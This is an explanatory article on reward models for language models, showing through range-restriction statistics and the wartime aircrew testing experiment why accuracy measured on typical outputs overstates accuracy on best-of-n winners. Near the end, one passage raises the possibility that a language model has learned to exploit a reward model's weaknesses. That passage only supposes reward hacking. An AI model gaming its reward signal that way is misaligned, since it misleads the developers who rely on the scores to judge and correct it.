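# Why reward model accuracy measured on typical outputs overstates accuracy on selected outputs

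## Reward models and the outputs their accuracy is measured on

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually text from a language model, to predict how much people would like them. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. Tens of thousands of human comparisons are enough to train one, and it can then score millions of outputs without anyone reading them.

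Developers usually test a reward model on typical outputs, meaning outputs sampled from a language model without selection by score. In practice, the reward model is used to select the outputs it scores highest, which then reach users or shape the next language model. Its agreement with human raters tends to be lower on these selected outputs than the test result suggests. Psychologists have studied a closely related problem, called range restriction, in entrance examinations and hiring tests since the early twentieth century.

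### Training on human comparisons

To train a reward model, a developer samples two outputs for the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions that direct scores are inconsistent, a problem that comparisons avoid. Two raters may give the same output a 7 and a 5, even though both would prefer it to the other output.

The reward model is a language model with an extra layer. In the usual design, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this layer takes the network's internal state at the end of the text and returns a single number, the score. Training fits these scores to the human choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If output A scores d points more than output B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give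 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

For each pair in the data, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred output scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training reduces the total penalty through small adjustments to the network, repeated over the whole data set. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

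The formula uses only the difference between two outputs' scores. Adding ten points to every output's score for one prompt would change no prediction, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Developers therefore judge a reward model mainly by its accuracy on comparisons they held back from training.

### Three ways of selecting by score

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, list three uses for a trained reward model: choosing among outputs when answering, choosing examples for further training, and providing the signal for reinforcement learning. All three select outputs by score.

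The usual way to choose an output at inference time is best-of-n. A language model writes n outputs to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call the method widely used, and Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer.

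Filtering applies the same step to training data. A developer samples several outputs for each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert describes), keeps the ones with the highest scores, and trains the language model further on them. The developer can keep either the top output for each prompt or the top outputs across all prompts, and these rules can select different outputs. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four outputs for each, selecting the five best outputs overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth.

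Comparisons between outputs to the same prompt don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Selecting from outputs pooled across prompts can therefore lower quality even if the reward model ranks the outputs to each prompt perfectly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained matched reward models and used each to select the top-scoring 30% of a pool. The model with the highest within-prompt accuracy (76.1%) selected outputs that human raters had scored 0.12 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by another model with 75.3% accuracy. Best-of-n compares only outputs to the same prompt, so it is the cleaner case for studying how selection affects accuracy.

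In reinforcement learning, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The cycle then repeats on the adjusted model's new outputs. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses prompts from a public data set of human preferences in this stage of training. It doesn't use the human labels here, and an open reward model supplies every reward.

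Reinforcement learning is a graded form of selection because it can favor higher-scoring outputs without discarding any. Developers normally add a penalty, with weight λ, for drifting away from the starting model. The distribution of outputs that best balances score against penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales. With λ at 0.5, if one output scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 7.4.

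### Two measures of agreement

In psychology, the criterion is the outcome that a score is meant to predict. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists absenteeism, staff turnover and job performance among the usual criteria in hiring. For a reward model, the criterion is the human rating.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of output pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the output that the human rater prefers. Random guessing would average 50%. The correlation between scores and ratings measures the strength and direction of their linear relation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Psychologists call the correlation between a score and its criterion the validity coefficient.

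Here are five invented outputs to one prompt, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Output | Score | Human rating | Rating minus mean rating | Score × (rating minus mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −2 | 2 | −3 | 6 |

Five outputs make ten pairs. The reward model scores A above B and C above D, but the rater puts both pairs in the opposite order. The scores and ratings agree on the other eight pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 80%. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each score's difference from the mean score (0) by the corresponding rating's difference from the mean rating (5). These products, shown in the last column, add up to 11. The squared score differences add up to 10 and the squared rating differences to 20, so the correlation is 11 / √(10 × 20), or 0.78.

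Correlation depends on the size of the gaps between ratings, while pairwise accuracy depends only on their order. If the rater had given B a 10 instead of an 8, the order of the outputs would be the same and pairwise accuracy would stay at 80%, but the correlation would drop to 0.69. Ties also need a rule. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski leave out pairs with equal ratings, whereas Sriraman and Block count half an error when one side has a tie and the other does not.

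The reward model orders 80% of the pairs correctly but gets the top two outputs in the wrong order, so best-of-5 would return A, which the rater gave a 6, instead of B, which the rater gave an 8.

### Sixteen answers to one prompt

Published accuracy figures are often measured on pairs of typical outputs. In one experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons of chat answers that all came from a single language model, and held some back for testing. Mean accuracy was 66.7% for their smallest reward models, 69.2% for models about fourteen times larger, and 71.5% for one larger still. Sriraman and Block's theory likewise defines a reward model's error on two "typical" responses, both drawn directly from the language model.

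Suppose a reward model agrees with raters on 75% of such pairs, and a developer uses it to choose among 16 answers to one prompt, which is an ordinary use. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this with 113 reward models in *RewardBench 2*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from one language model and treated the top-scoring answer as the language model's reply.

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. The 75% is the accuracy on a pair picked at random from such a set, and the two answers in a random pair are on average between five and six places apart in the score ranking. The developer's choice depends on the answers at the top, but the highest-scoring answer appears in only 15 of the 120 pairs, and the top two form only one pair. A reward model could rank the best four answers in reverse order, getting six pairs wrong, and lose only five percentage points of accuracy on that prompt.

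Larger samples do not fix this, because typical pairs rarely consist of two outputs that score as high as winners usually do. By definition, one typical output in ten scores in the top tenth, while the winner of 16 scores there 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). Both outputs in a typical pair score in the top tenth about once in a hundred pairs, so a test on a thousand typical pairs contains about ten such pairs. Two winners from separate batches of 16 answers to the same prompt both score there about two-thirds of the time.

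Comparisons between winners matter even though best-of-16 returns only one, because a developer who moves from 16 samples to 64 is in effect choosing among four winners of 16. Each further increase in n makes the result depend more on telling apart outputs that already score highly. Reinforcement learning has the same effect as training goes on, because outputs that used to be among the language model's highest-scoring become its ordinary outputs.

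Some benchmarks do test a choice among several outputs. *RMGAP* (2026) counts a success only when the preferred output outscores every alternative, and Malik and colleagues mostly set one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. Scores on such tests are lower partly because one error in three comparisons is enough to fail. Malik and colleagues also chose their candidates to differ in correctness, not for high reward model scores, so low accuracy on their benchmark is weak evidence of how accurate a reward model is on the outputs it selects.

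### The parallel with an entrance test

Employers, armies and universities selected people by score long before anyone selected text that way, and the two kinds of selection correspond closely. The entrance test supplies the score, job performance is the criterion, applicants correspond to typical outputs, and the people hired correspond to selected outputs. The American armed services traditionally checked their aptitude tests against recruits' performance in training, partly because those data were available and reasonably reliable, according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) treats medical school admission in the same terms, with a test's predictive validity defined as the correlation of its scores with a later outcome such as success in the course.

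The parallel with hiring fails in one important way, because the fifteen answers that lost to the winner still exist and a rater can judge any of them in a little time. A rejected applicant never does the job, so nobody can record how well he would have done it. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call this the problem of selective labels. It also affects courts that grant bail and banks that lend, since a bank cannot see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Getting the missing results takes special arrangements, as in a study of learner drivers, mentioned by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which the researchers let those who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway.

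The developer's problem is also the reverse of the employer's. An employer knows the correlation between test scores and job performance among the people it hired, and has to infer what it would have been among everyone who applied. A developer usually knows how well the reward model agrees with raters on typical outputs and wants the figure for selected ones, which it can get by paying for new ratings. SIOP warns that a supervisor who knows an employee's test score may let it influence the performance rating. For the same reason, raters of AI outputs should not see the reward model's scores.

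A reward model's agreement with human raters can be lower on selected outputs than on typical ones for two reasons. The first is that selected outputs resemble one another more, which makes them harder to tell apart. In that case the reward model is no worse than before, and choosing by score still helps. The second is that, among the highest-scoring outputs, a higher score no longer goes with higher quality. In that case a developer who samples more outputs and selects more strictly may end up with worse ones. A fall in agreement from 75% to 60% could have either cause.

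## Range restriction in the selection of people

When a university admits only the applicants with the highest test scores, its students' scores vary less than the applicants' scores. Psychologists call it range restriction when scores vary less in the sample studied than in the population of interest. Range restriction usually lowers the correlation between the score and the outcome the test is meant to predict, even when the test predicts each person's outcome just as accurately.

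The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean, measures the spread of scores. Psychologists write u for the standard deviation after selection divided by the standard deviation before it. If the standard deviation is 100 points among applicants and 60 among admitted students, u is 0.6. The arithmetic is simplest for direct selection, in which the institution selects on the same score whose validity it wants to measure.

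Researchers who overlook range restriction can mistake a useful test for a useless one. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) describes a dispute over the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), the American tests for admission to graduate study. In 2015 three astronomers found that colleagues who had won competitive research fellowships had widely varying scores on the physics test, and concluded that they had no evidence the test could predict success. The American Astronomical Society later called on graduate programs to drop the tests or give them less weight. But a student admitted with a low score probably has some other strength that the program noticed. Small cites a meta-analysis of broader data that found a correlation of 0.5 between GRE subject test scores and faculty ratings of students.

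### Pearson's formulas and Thorndike's cases

The mathematics of range restriction comes from evolutionary biology. Some biologists had hoped that the correlation between the sizes of two organs would be the same in every local race of a species and could therefore identify the species. In 1903 the English statistician Karl Pearson published formulas for how natural selection changes such correlations, which meant that the correlations should differ between races with different histories of selection. Glaisher (1902), in his *Referee's report* to the Royal Society, thought the questions did not need so much mathematics. He was right about selection on a single score, which needs only a few lines.

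Psychologists adopted the formulas because they had the same problem when selecting people. In *Problems and Techniques*, a report on the testing of American aircrew in the Second World War, Thorndike (1947) sorted Pearson's results for a single selection variable into cases. Case 1 covers direct selection on the scores when the psychologist knows the standard deviation of the criterion before and after selection, which Thorndike said was rare. Case 2 covers the same selection when the psychologist knows the two standard deviations of the scores instead. Case 3 covers selection on a third variable.

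Psychologists usually cite the cases from Thorndike's textbook *Personnel Selection*, which followed in 1949. Revelle notes in the documentation for a statistical program that the textbook has four cases and later authors renumbered them, so "Case 2" in another book may mean something else.

### The Army Air Forces experiment

In January 1942 the US Army Air Forces began selecting aircrew by aptitude tests. Applicants first took a Qualifying Examination, which at different times eliminated between 25 and 50 percent of them. The rest took a longer set of written and apparatus tests. Psychologists combined the results into a stanine, a score from 1 to 9, for each aircrew job. As the war went on they raised the minimum stanine until it excluded some 70 percent of those who took these longer tests. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, notes that this left no training records for the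 men the tests had rejected.

The older handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the obvious remedy, which is to hire some applicants as an experiment, whatever their test scores. *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) records wartime objections to such a study. Some regular officers thought it unwise to risk exposing serious defects in a procedure that seemed to work. Others wanted to leave research to peacetime, or thought the tests had already proved their value. The psychologists had Pearson's formulas, but they wanted to check the assumptions behind them. They also expected a record of how low-scoring men fared to convince people more than a calculation would.

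The Army Air Forces approved the study in June 1943. About 40 examining boards around the country offered applicants a chance to skip several months of college courses and start pilot training sooner. Everyone who accepted took the Qualifying Examination, but the boards ignored the result and turned men away only for physical defects or a criminal record. They recruited 1,311 men. The planners left the stanines off the men's service records so that flying instructors would not know who was predicted to fail.

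The recruits' average age was a little over 21. A quarter had not finished high school, a third had never been in an airplane, and 42 percent failed the Qualifying Examination. They had all applied for a desirable job, so they represented applicants for pilot training rather than young men in general.

Of the 1,143 men who entered preflight school, 265 became pilots. Flanagan reports that 16 of the 442 men with stanines of 1 to 3 graduated, compared with 113 of the 199 with stanines of 7 to 9.

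Thorndike compared the validity of the tests in a total group of 1,036 men and in the 136 of them who had passed the Qualifying Examination and reached a pilot stanine of 7, the standard for admission at the end of the war.

| Test | All 1,036 men | The 136 who met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine (composite) | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
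| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The validities that later writers usually quote, 0.64 and 0.18, are for the pilot stanine, a score that combined many tests. DuBois's tables show that the criterion was completing preflight and primary flying school, the first two stages of training, and that the psychologists excluded men who dropped out for physical or administrative reasons. Flanagan gives 0.66 for the whole course. DuBois's tables also give a validity of 0.59 under a milder restriction, which required men only to have passed the Qualifying Examination.

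Because each man either passed or failed, these are biserial correlations, which estimate what the correlation would be with a continuous measure of flying skill.

In the whole group, the composite predicted success far better than any single test. Among the 136 selected men, Instrument Comprehension and General Information both predicted it better than the composite that included them. A psychologist who had only those men's records might have discarded the composite, even though it predicted poorly among them partly because it had been used to select them. Thorndike warned that 136 men are too few for exact values, and he relied only on the size of the drop.

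### Why the correlation falls

Case 2 follows from two assumptions. The average criterion value rises with the score along a straight line with slope b, and people's criterion values scatter around that line with the same standard deviation, s, at every score.

Suppose a university admits everyone with a test score above 600. Every applicant who scored 650 gets in, so the average grade at that score and the scatter around it are the same among admitted students as among applicants. This is true at every score above the cutoff, so the admitted students have the same slope b and the same scatter s as the applicants. The slope and scatter would also stay the same if the university admitted a random half of the people at each score. They can change if the university considers anything besides the score, so Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection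 Assumptions Are Violated*, add selection on the score alone to the conditions for the formula.

Students' grades vary because their scores differ and because people with the same score differ. The scores contribute b times the standard deviation of the scores, and the scatter contributes s. Squared standard deviations add up, so:

(SD of criterion)² = (b × SD of scores)² + s²

The correlation is the part of the spread that comes from the scores, divided by the whole:

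correlation = (b × SD of scores) / (SD of criterion)

Selection reduces the standard deviation of the scores but doesn't change b or s. Halving that standard deviation halves the numerator of the fraction. The denominator shrinks by less because the scatter is unchanged, so the correlation falls. But if the university predicts each student's grade from the line, its typical error is still s, the same as it would have been among all applicants.

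Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrated range restriction with 5,000 simulated people whose scores and job performance correlated at 0.60. Keeping only the people with scores in the upper half lowered the correlation to 0.40 but did not change the regression line.

They also calculated how much the correlation falls as selection becomes stricter. If the correlation starts at 0.50 and scores are normally distributed, selecting the top half reduces the standard deviation to 60 percent of its original value and the correlation to 0.33. Selecting the top tenth reduces them to 41 percent and 0.23, and selecting the top twentieth reduces them to 37 percent and 0.21. Most of the loss comes from removing the lower half, which reduces the spread far more than any later cut can.

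### Correcting from the selected to all applicants

The correlation between the scores and the criterion is r among the people selected and R among all applicants. To derive R from r, we can measure the criterion in units of its standard deviation among the selected people. In that group, the part of the criterion predicted by the scores then has standard deviation r, and the remaining part has standard deviation s. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of 1, which gives s² = 1 − r².

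Among all applicants the standard deviation of the scores is larger by a factor of 1/u. The slope is the same, so the scores now contribute r/u. The scatter is also the same, so the squared standard deviation of the criterion is r²/u² + 1 − r². Dividing the part that comes from the scores by the whole gives Thorndike's formula:

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

The same relation solved for r goes downward, from all applicants to the selected.

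In the university example, test scores have a standard deviation of 100 among applicants and 60 among students. Suppose that, among the students, test scores and first-year grades correlate at 0.30 and grades have a standard deviation of 0.5 grade points.

1. The selection ratio of spreads, u, is 60/100 = 0.6, so r/u is 0.30/0.6 = 0.50.
2. Under the square root, 1 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 1.16, whose root is 1.077.
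3. R is 0.50/1.077 = 0.46.

We can check the correlation of 0.46 using the regression line. Its slope is 0.30 × 0.5/60, or 0.25 grade points for every 100 points on the test, and the scatter around it is 0.5 × √0.91, or 0.48 grade points. Among all applicants, one standard deviation of test scores is 100 points, which corresponds to 0.25 grade points. The standard deviation of their grades would be √(0.25² + 0.48²), or 0.54, so the correlation would be 0.25/0.54, or 0.46.

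Psychologists correct correlations upward because they use a test on everybody who applies. The Army Air Forces had to decide about each man before training him, so Thorndike argued that the weights in the stanine should reflect how well each test predicted success among all the men tested. Correcting upward also makes results comparable. If one school admits half its applicants and another a tenth, the same test will show different correlations in the two schools because their admission rates differ.

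The corrections were large. For 20 classes in primary pilot training, about 137,000 men, Thorndike gives a median validity of 0.41 before correction and 0.52 after. For navigators, the median rose from 0.43 to 0.61. A second method, which fitted the line directly to the pass rates at each stanine, gave 0.50 for pilots and 0.59 for navigators. The agreement is reassuring, though both methods assume normally distributed scores. Pearson's formula is also not strictly right for pass-or-fail outcomes. When the psychologists tried it on artificial data with a known answer, its estimates were too low, by 20 percent in the most extreme case.

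The experiment allows a rougher check of the formula on data from real men. By DuBois's counts, about 9 percent of those tested had a pilot stanine of 7, 3 percent had an 8 and 2 percent had a 9. These proportions imply a standard deviation of about 0.70 among men who scored 7 or higher, compared with 2.04 among everyone tested, so u was about 0.34. Putting r = 0.18 into the formula gives R = 0.47, well below the 0.64 observed in the experiment.

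This gap is weak evidence against the formula. If the correlation among the 136 men had been 0.27 instead of 0.18, the formula would have given 0.64. The standard error of an ordinary correlation is about 0.08 in a sample this size, and a biserial correlation has a larger one, so chance could easily account for the difference. The men had also passed a second test, which Case 2 does not account for. Range restriction can explain most of the drop from 0.64 to 0.18, but these data are not enough to determine whether it explains all of it. Strict selection also magnifies errors when the correlation is corrected upward. Here, an error of 0.09 in the observed correlation became an error of 0.17 in the corrected one.

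### When selection raises a correlation

Selection on a score occasionally widens the spread. If eight of ten applicants score 50 and the other two score 60 and 90, rejecting everyone at 50 raises the standard deviation from 12 to 15. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses the term "range enhancement" for cases where the sample has a wider spread than the population. In *The Occurrence of an Increase in Correlation with Explicit Selection*, McGuire (1986) used a small data set to show that the correlation can then rise, and warned against dismissing such a result as an artifact. The formula still works, with u above 1.

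The correlation can also go up when the spread narrows, if the relation is curved or the scatter is uneven. In the invented example below, a shop hires eight applicants with test scores from 1 to 8 and records how many sales each makes in the first week. The two sales columns show alternative outcomes for the same eight people.

| Test score | Sales if the relation is curved | Sales if the scatter is uneven |
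|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 |
| **Correlation, all eight** | **0.73** | **0.62** |
| **Correlation, top four** | **0.99** | **0.75** |

In the curved case, the test is too hard for the weaker applicants. Those who scored 1 to 4 were mostly guessing, and their scores don't correlate with their sales. From 5 upward, sales rise steadily with the score. Hiring only the top four removes the flat part of the curve, so the correlation rises from 0.73 to 0.99 even though the standard deviation of the scores falls by half.

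In the uneven case, a single straight line, rising by one sale per point, fits the whole range. Applicants in the lower half are each four sales off the line, and those in the upper half are each one sale off. Selection therefore removes most of the scatter around the line along with half of the spread in scores, and the correlation rises from 0.62 to 0.75.

A psychologist who saw only the top four in the uneven case, and knew that u was 0.49, would correct the correlation from 0.75 up to 0.92, but the true figure is 0.62. The psychologist could not detect the mistake from the sales of the four people hired, because the false assumption is about the people who were turned away.

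If the regression line instead flattens at high scores, or if people scatter more widely around it there, the correlation among those selected falls further than the formula predicts.

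## Predicting the fall from typical to best-of-n outputs

Thorndike's Case 2 formula estimates the correlation before selection from the correlation after it. A developer who has tested a reward model on typical outputs needs the opposite calculation. Solved for r, the correlation after selection, the formula becomes:

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Here R is the correlation between scores and human ratings among typical outputs to one prompt. For best-of-n, u is the standard deviation of the winners' scores divided by that of the typical outputs' scores. Revelle mentions in his program's documentation that it can find restricted as well as unrestricted correlations. Le and Schmidt give a longer version of the formula in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, which allows for measurement error and reduces to the formula above if both measures are perfectly reliable.

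Best-of-n fits Case 2 well because an output's score is the only property of it that affects its chance of winning. Among outputs with the same score, the winners are a random sample, so selection doesn't change the slope of the line relating ratings to scores or the scatter of ratings around it. That scatter includes the raters' inconsistency as well as the reward model's errors.

### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

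Developers usually report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line with even scatter relates them, the conversion is:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(R)/π

The term arcsin(R) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is R. Richard Greiner published an equivalent result in 1909. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the conversion for psychologists who wanted to explain correlations to people without statistical training. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, apply it to the heights of fathers and sons, which have a correlation of 0.40. If we pick two fathers at random, there is a 63% chance that the taller one has the taller son.

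Greiner's result was about the rank correlation now called Kendall's tau. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) points out that tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy, minus 1.

The gap between two outputs' ratings has one part that follows from their scores and another that comes from the scatter. The angle comes from dividing the score gap and the scatter gap by their standard deviations and plotting them as a point, with the score gap on the horizontal axis and the scatter gap on the vertical axis. Because the two gaps are independent and normal, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

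In the right half of the plot, the first output has the higher score. The rater still prefers the second output if the scatter gap is negative and large enough to outweigh the score gap. Those points fill a wedge 90° − arcsin(R) wide at the bottom of the right half. The right half covers 180°, so the reward model is correct in the remaining 90° + arcsin(R). Accuracy therefore rises from 50% when R is 0 and the wedge fills half the space to 100% when R is 1 and the wedge disappears.

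The conversion is only approximate for data that are not normally distributed. The five invented outputs in the first section had a correlation of 0.78, which converts to 78%, while counting the pairs gave 80%. With the higher rating for output B, the correlation was 0.69, which converts to 74%, but counting the pairs still gave 80%.

### A shorter rule

Combining the two formulas gives a rule that needs only the accuracy and u. Let θ be the angle π × (accuracy − 1/2), which is the same as arcsin(R). In degrees, every percentage point of accuracy above 50 adds 1.8° to θ. The tangent of this angle is:

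tan θ = R / √(1 − R²)

If we measure ratings in standard deviations, the top of this fraction is the spread in ratings that the scores account for and the bottom is the scatter. Selection multiplies the top by u and leaves the bottom alone. Therefore:

tan θ (after selection) = u × tan θ (before selection)

The algebra agrees. Dividing r by √(1 − r²) cancels the square root in the downward formula and leaves Ru/√(1 − R²).

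To use the rule, a developer converts the accuracy on typical pairs to an angle θ, multiplies its tangent by u, and converts the result back to an accuracy. For a reward model with 75% accuracy, θ is 45° and its tangent is 1, so the new tangent is u.

### A reward model with 75% accuracy

An accuracy of 75% on typical pairs corresponds to R = 0.71. To predict the accuracy on winner pairs, we need to know how much the scores of winners vary. If typical scores are normal, this is the standard deviation of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution. It has no simple exact formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

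u ≈ 0.5675 − 0.4205 × arctan(0.5556 × [ln(ln n) − 0.9148])

The variance, u², is about 0.49 for n = 4, 0.295 for n = 16 and 0.20 for n = 64. The table below gives the predictions for this reward model. Quality means the human rating, and both scores and quality are in standard deviations above the average typical output.

| Outputs sampled (n) | u | Accuracy on winner pairs | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | How often the winner beats a typical output |
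|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 69% | 1.03 | 0.73 | 71% |
| 16 | 0.54 | 66% | 1.77 | 1.25 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.45 | 64% | 2.34 | 1.66 | 90% |

Accuracy falls by about nine percentage points at n = 16 because winners have similar scores, even though the reward model makes the same kinds of errors as before. Two typical outputs differ in score by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while two winners of 16 differ by about 0.61. The second figure follows from the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page on the average largest value in a normal sample. A winner of 16 scores 1.77 on average. The higher-scoring of two such winners is the winner of all 32 outputs, which averages 2.07, or 0.30 more. The lower-scoring one must therefore average 0.30 less than 1.77.

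Two outputs whose scores are one standard deviation apart have a 76% chance of being ranked correctly, whether they are typical outputs or best-of-n winners. But nearly half of typical pairs are at least that far apart, compared with about a fifth of winner pairs at n = 16.

Most of the fall happens at small n, and going from 64 samples to 1,024 lowers the predicted accuracy only from 64% to 61%. Keeping every output above a cutoff narrows the scores more than best-of-n does, because the winner of a weak batch can have a fairly ordinary score. Dunbar and Linn give a u of 0.41 for keeping the top tenth, so a developer who kept the top tenth of a large batch of outputs to one prompt should expect about 62% accuracy among them.

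The figures in the table are approximate because the distribution of winners' scores is not quite normal and has a longer tail above the average than below it. Using the actual distribution lowers each predicted accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which is small compared with the sampling error in most tests on human ratings.

Differences between prompts matter more, because the rule applies to one prompt at a time, while a published accuracy is usually an average over many. Suppose a reward model is 90% accurate on half of the prompts and 60% accurate on the other half, for an average of 75%. Applied to that average, the rule predicts that best-of-16 would lower accuracy to 66%. But best-of-16 would lower the two halves to 83% and 56%, which average 69%, so applying the rule to the overall average overstates the fall. If there are enough ratings, it is better to apply the rule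 to groups of prompts with similar accuracy and then average the results.

A developer can also measure u without hiring raters by drawing many batches of 16 outputs to the same prompt, scoring them, and dividing the standard deviation of the top scores from each batch by the standard deviation of all the scores. This is safer than taking u from the table if typical scores are skewed or clustered.

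Measuring u is especially important in reinforcement learning, where the bell-curve calculation predicts no fall in accuracy. The ideal balance between score and drift multiplies each output's probability by e^(score/λ). If the scores are normal, this moves the whole distribution upward without narrowing it. With a standard deviation of one point and λ at 0.5, the average score rises by two points but u stays at 1, the value at which the rule predicts no fall. Actual training only approximates this distribution, and it may narrow the scores for other reasons.

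### Comparing reward models

If u is the same for two reward models, the one with higher accuracy on typical pairs also has higher predicted accuracy on winner pairs, though the difference between them changes. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 66.7% for the smallest reward models to 71.5% for the largest. The rule would predict about 60% and 63% on pairs of best-of-16 winners.

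This is one reason a benchmark can help in choosing a reward model even if its accuracy figures don't carry over to selected outputs. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on their benchmark and the models' average best-of-16 results on other tasks. Their benchmark doesn't use typical pairs, so the result doesn't test the rule, but it does show that benchmark accuracy can rank reward models well.

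### Quality rises while accuracy falls

Average quality is linear in the score, so the selected output's expected quality is R times its expected score. For the reward model with 75% accuracy, that is about 0.7 standard deviations above average at n = 4, 1.2 at n = 16 and 1.7 at n = 64. Sriraman and Block prefer to measure best-of-n by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected output beats one from a reference model, with ties counting half. The predicted win rate also rises steadily, from 50% with one sample to 90% with 64.

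The rise does not depend on the reward model being accurate. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that expected quality never falls as n grows if the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. A weaker reward model only makes the gains smaller. Under weaker assumptions, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate if the developer tunes n and the reward model's pairwise error on typical outputs is small. They also find that a large n can reduce quality. A small average error still allows serious errors among the few highest-scoring outputs, a possibility that the straight line in Case 2 rules out.

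Accuracy can fall while average quality rises. The winner's average quality reflects all the selection so far, including the easy rejection of low-scoring outputs. Accuracy on winner pairs measures how well the reward model can choose among the outputs that remain. In the example, going from one sample to four raises average quality by 0.73 standard deviations, going to 16 adds 0.52, and going to 64 adds 0.41. Each step takes four times as much computation as the one before.

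A fall in accuracy matters even when the narrower range of scores explains all of it and selecting by score still improves the outputs. The reported 75% describes choices between typical outputs, but a system that already uses best-of-16 makes different choices.

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to increase n from 16 to 64, which amounts to choosing the best of four best-of-16 winners. In validation, choosing the best of four typical outputs raised quality by 0.73 standard deviations, so the developer might expect a similar gain. The extra computation would actually raise quality by 0.41 standard deviations, a little over half the expected gain.

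A developer can make the same mistake when using the reward model instead of raters to compare two similar versions of a product that both use best-of-16. The score would match the rater's preference for about 66% of output pairs, so each comparison is weaker evidence than the validation result suggests.

Developers who don't know about the expected fall can also make the opposite error. If a reward model has 75% accuracy on typical pairs, we should expect 66% on pairs of winners of 16 even when nothing has gone wrong. A developer who sees that 66% might think that the language model has learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and replace the reward model. This would be like discarding the aircrew composite because it predicted poorly among men it had already selected.

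### Why the winner's score overstates its quality

In this example, the output that best-of-n selects has a higher average score than average quality whenever n is at least 2. At n = 16, its score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality averages only 1.25 standard deviations above. This is regression to the mean. An output can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is usually both good and overrated.

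Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each value with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

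This example also shows that disappointment can occur without a bad choice. The three options are equally good, so none is the wrong choice, yet the expected disappointment is larger than it would be if their values differed. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper gives revised figures for options with different values. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the choice is right 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

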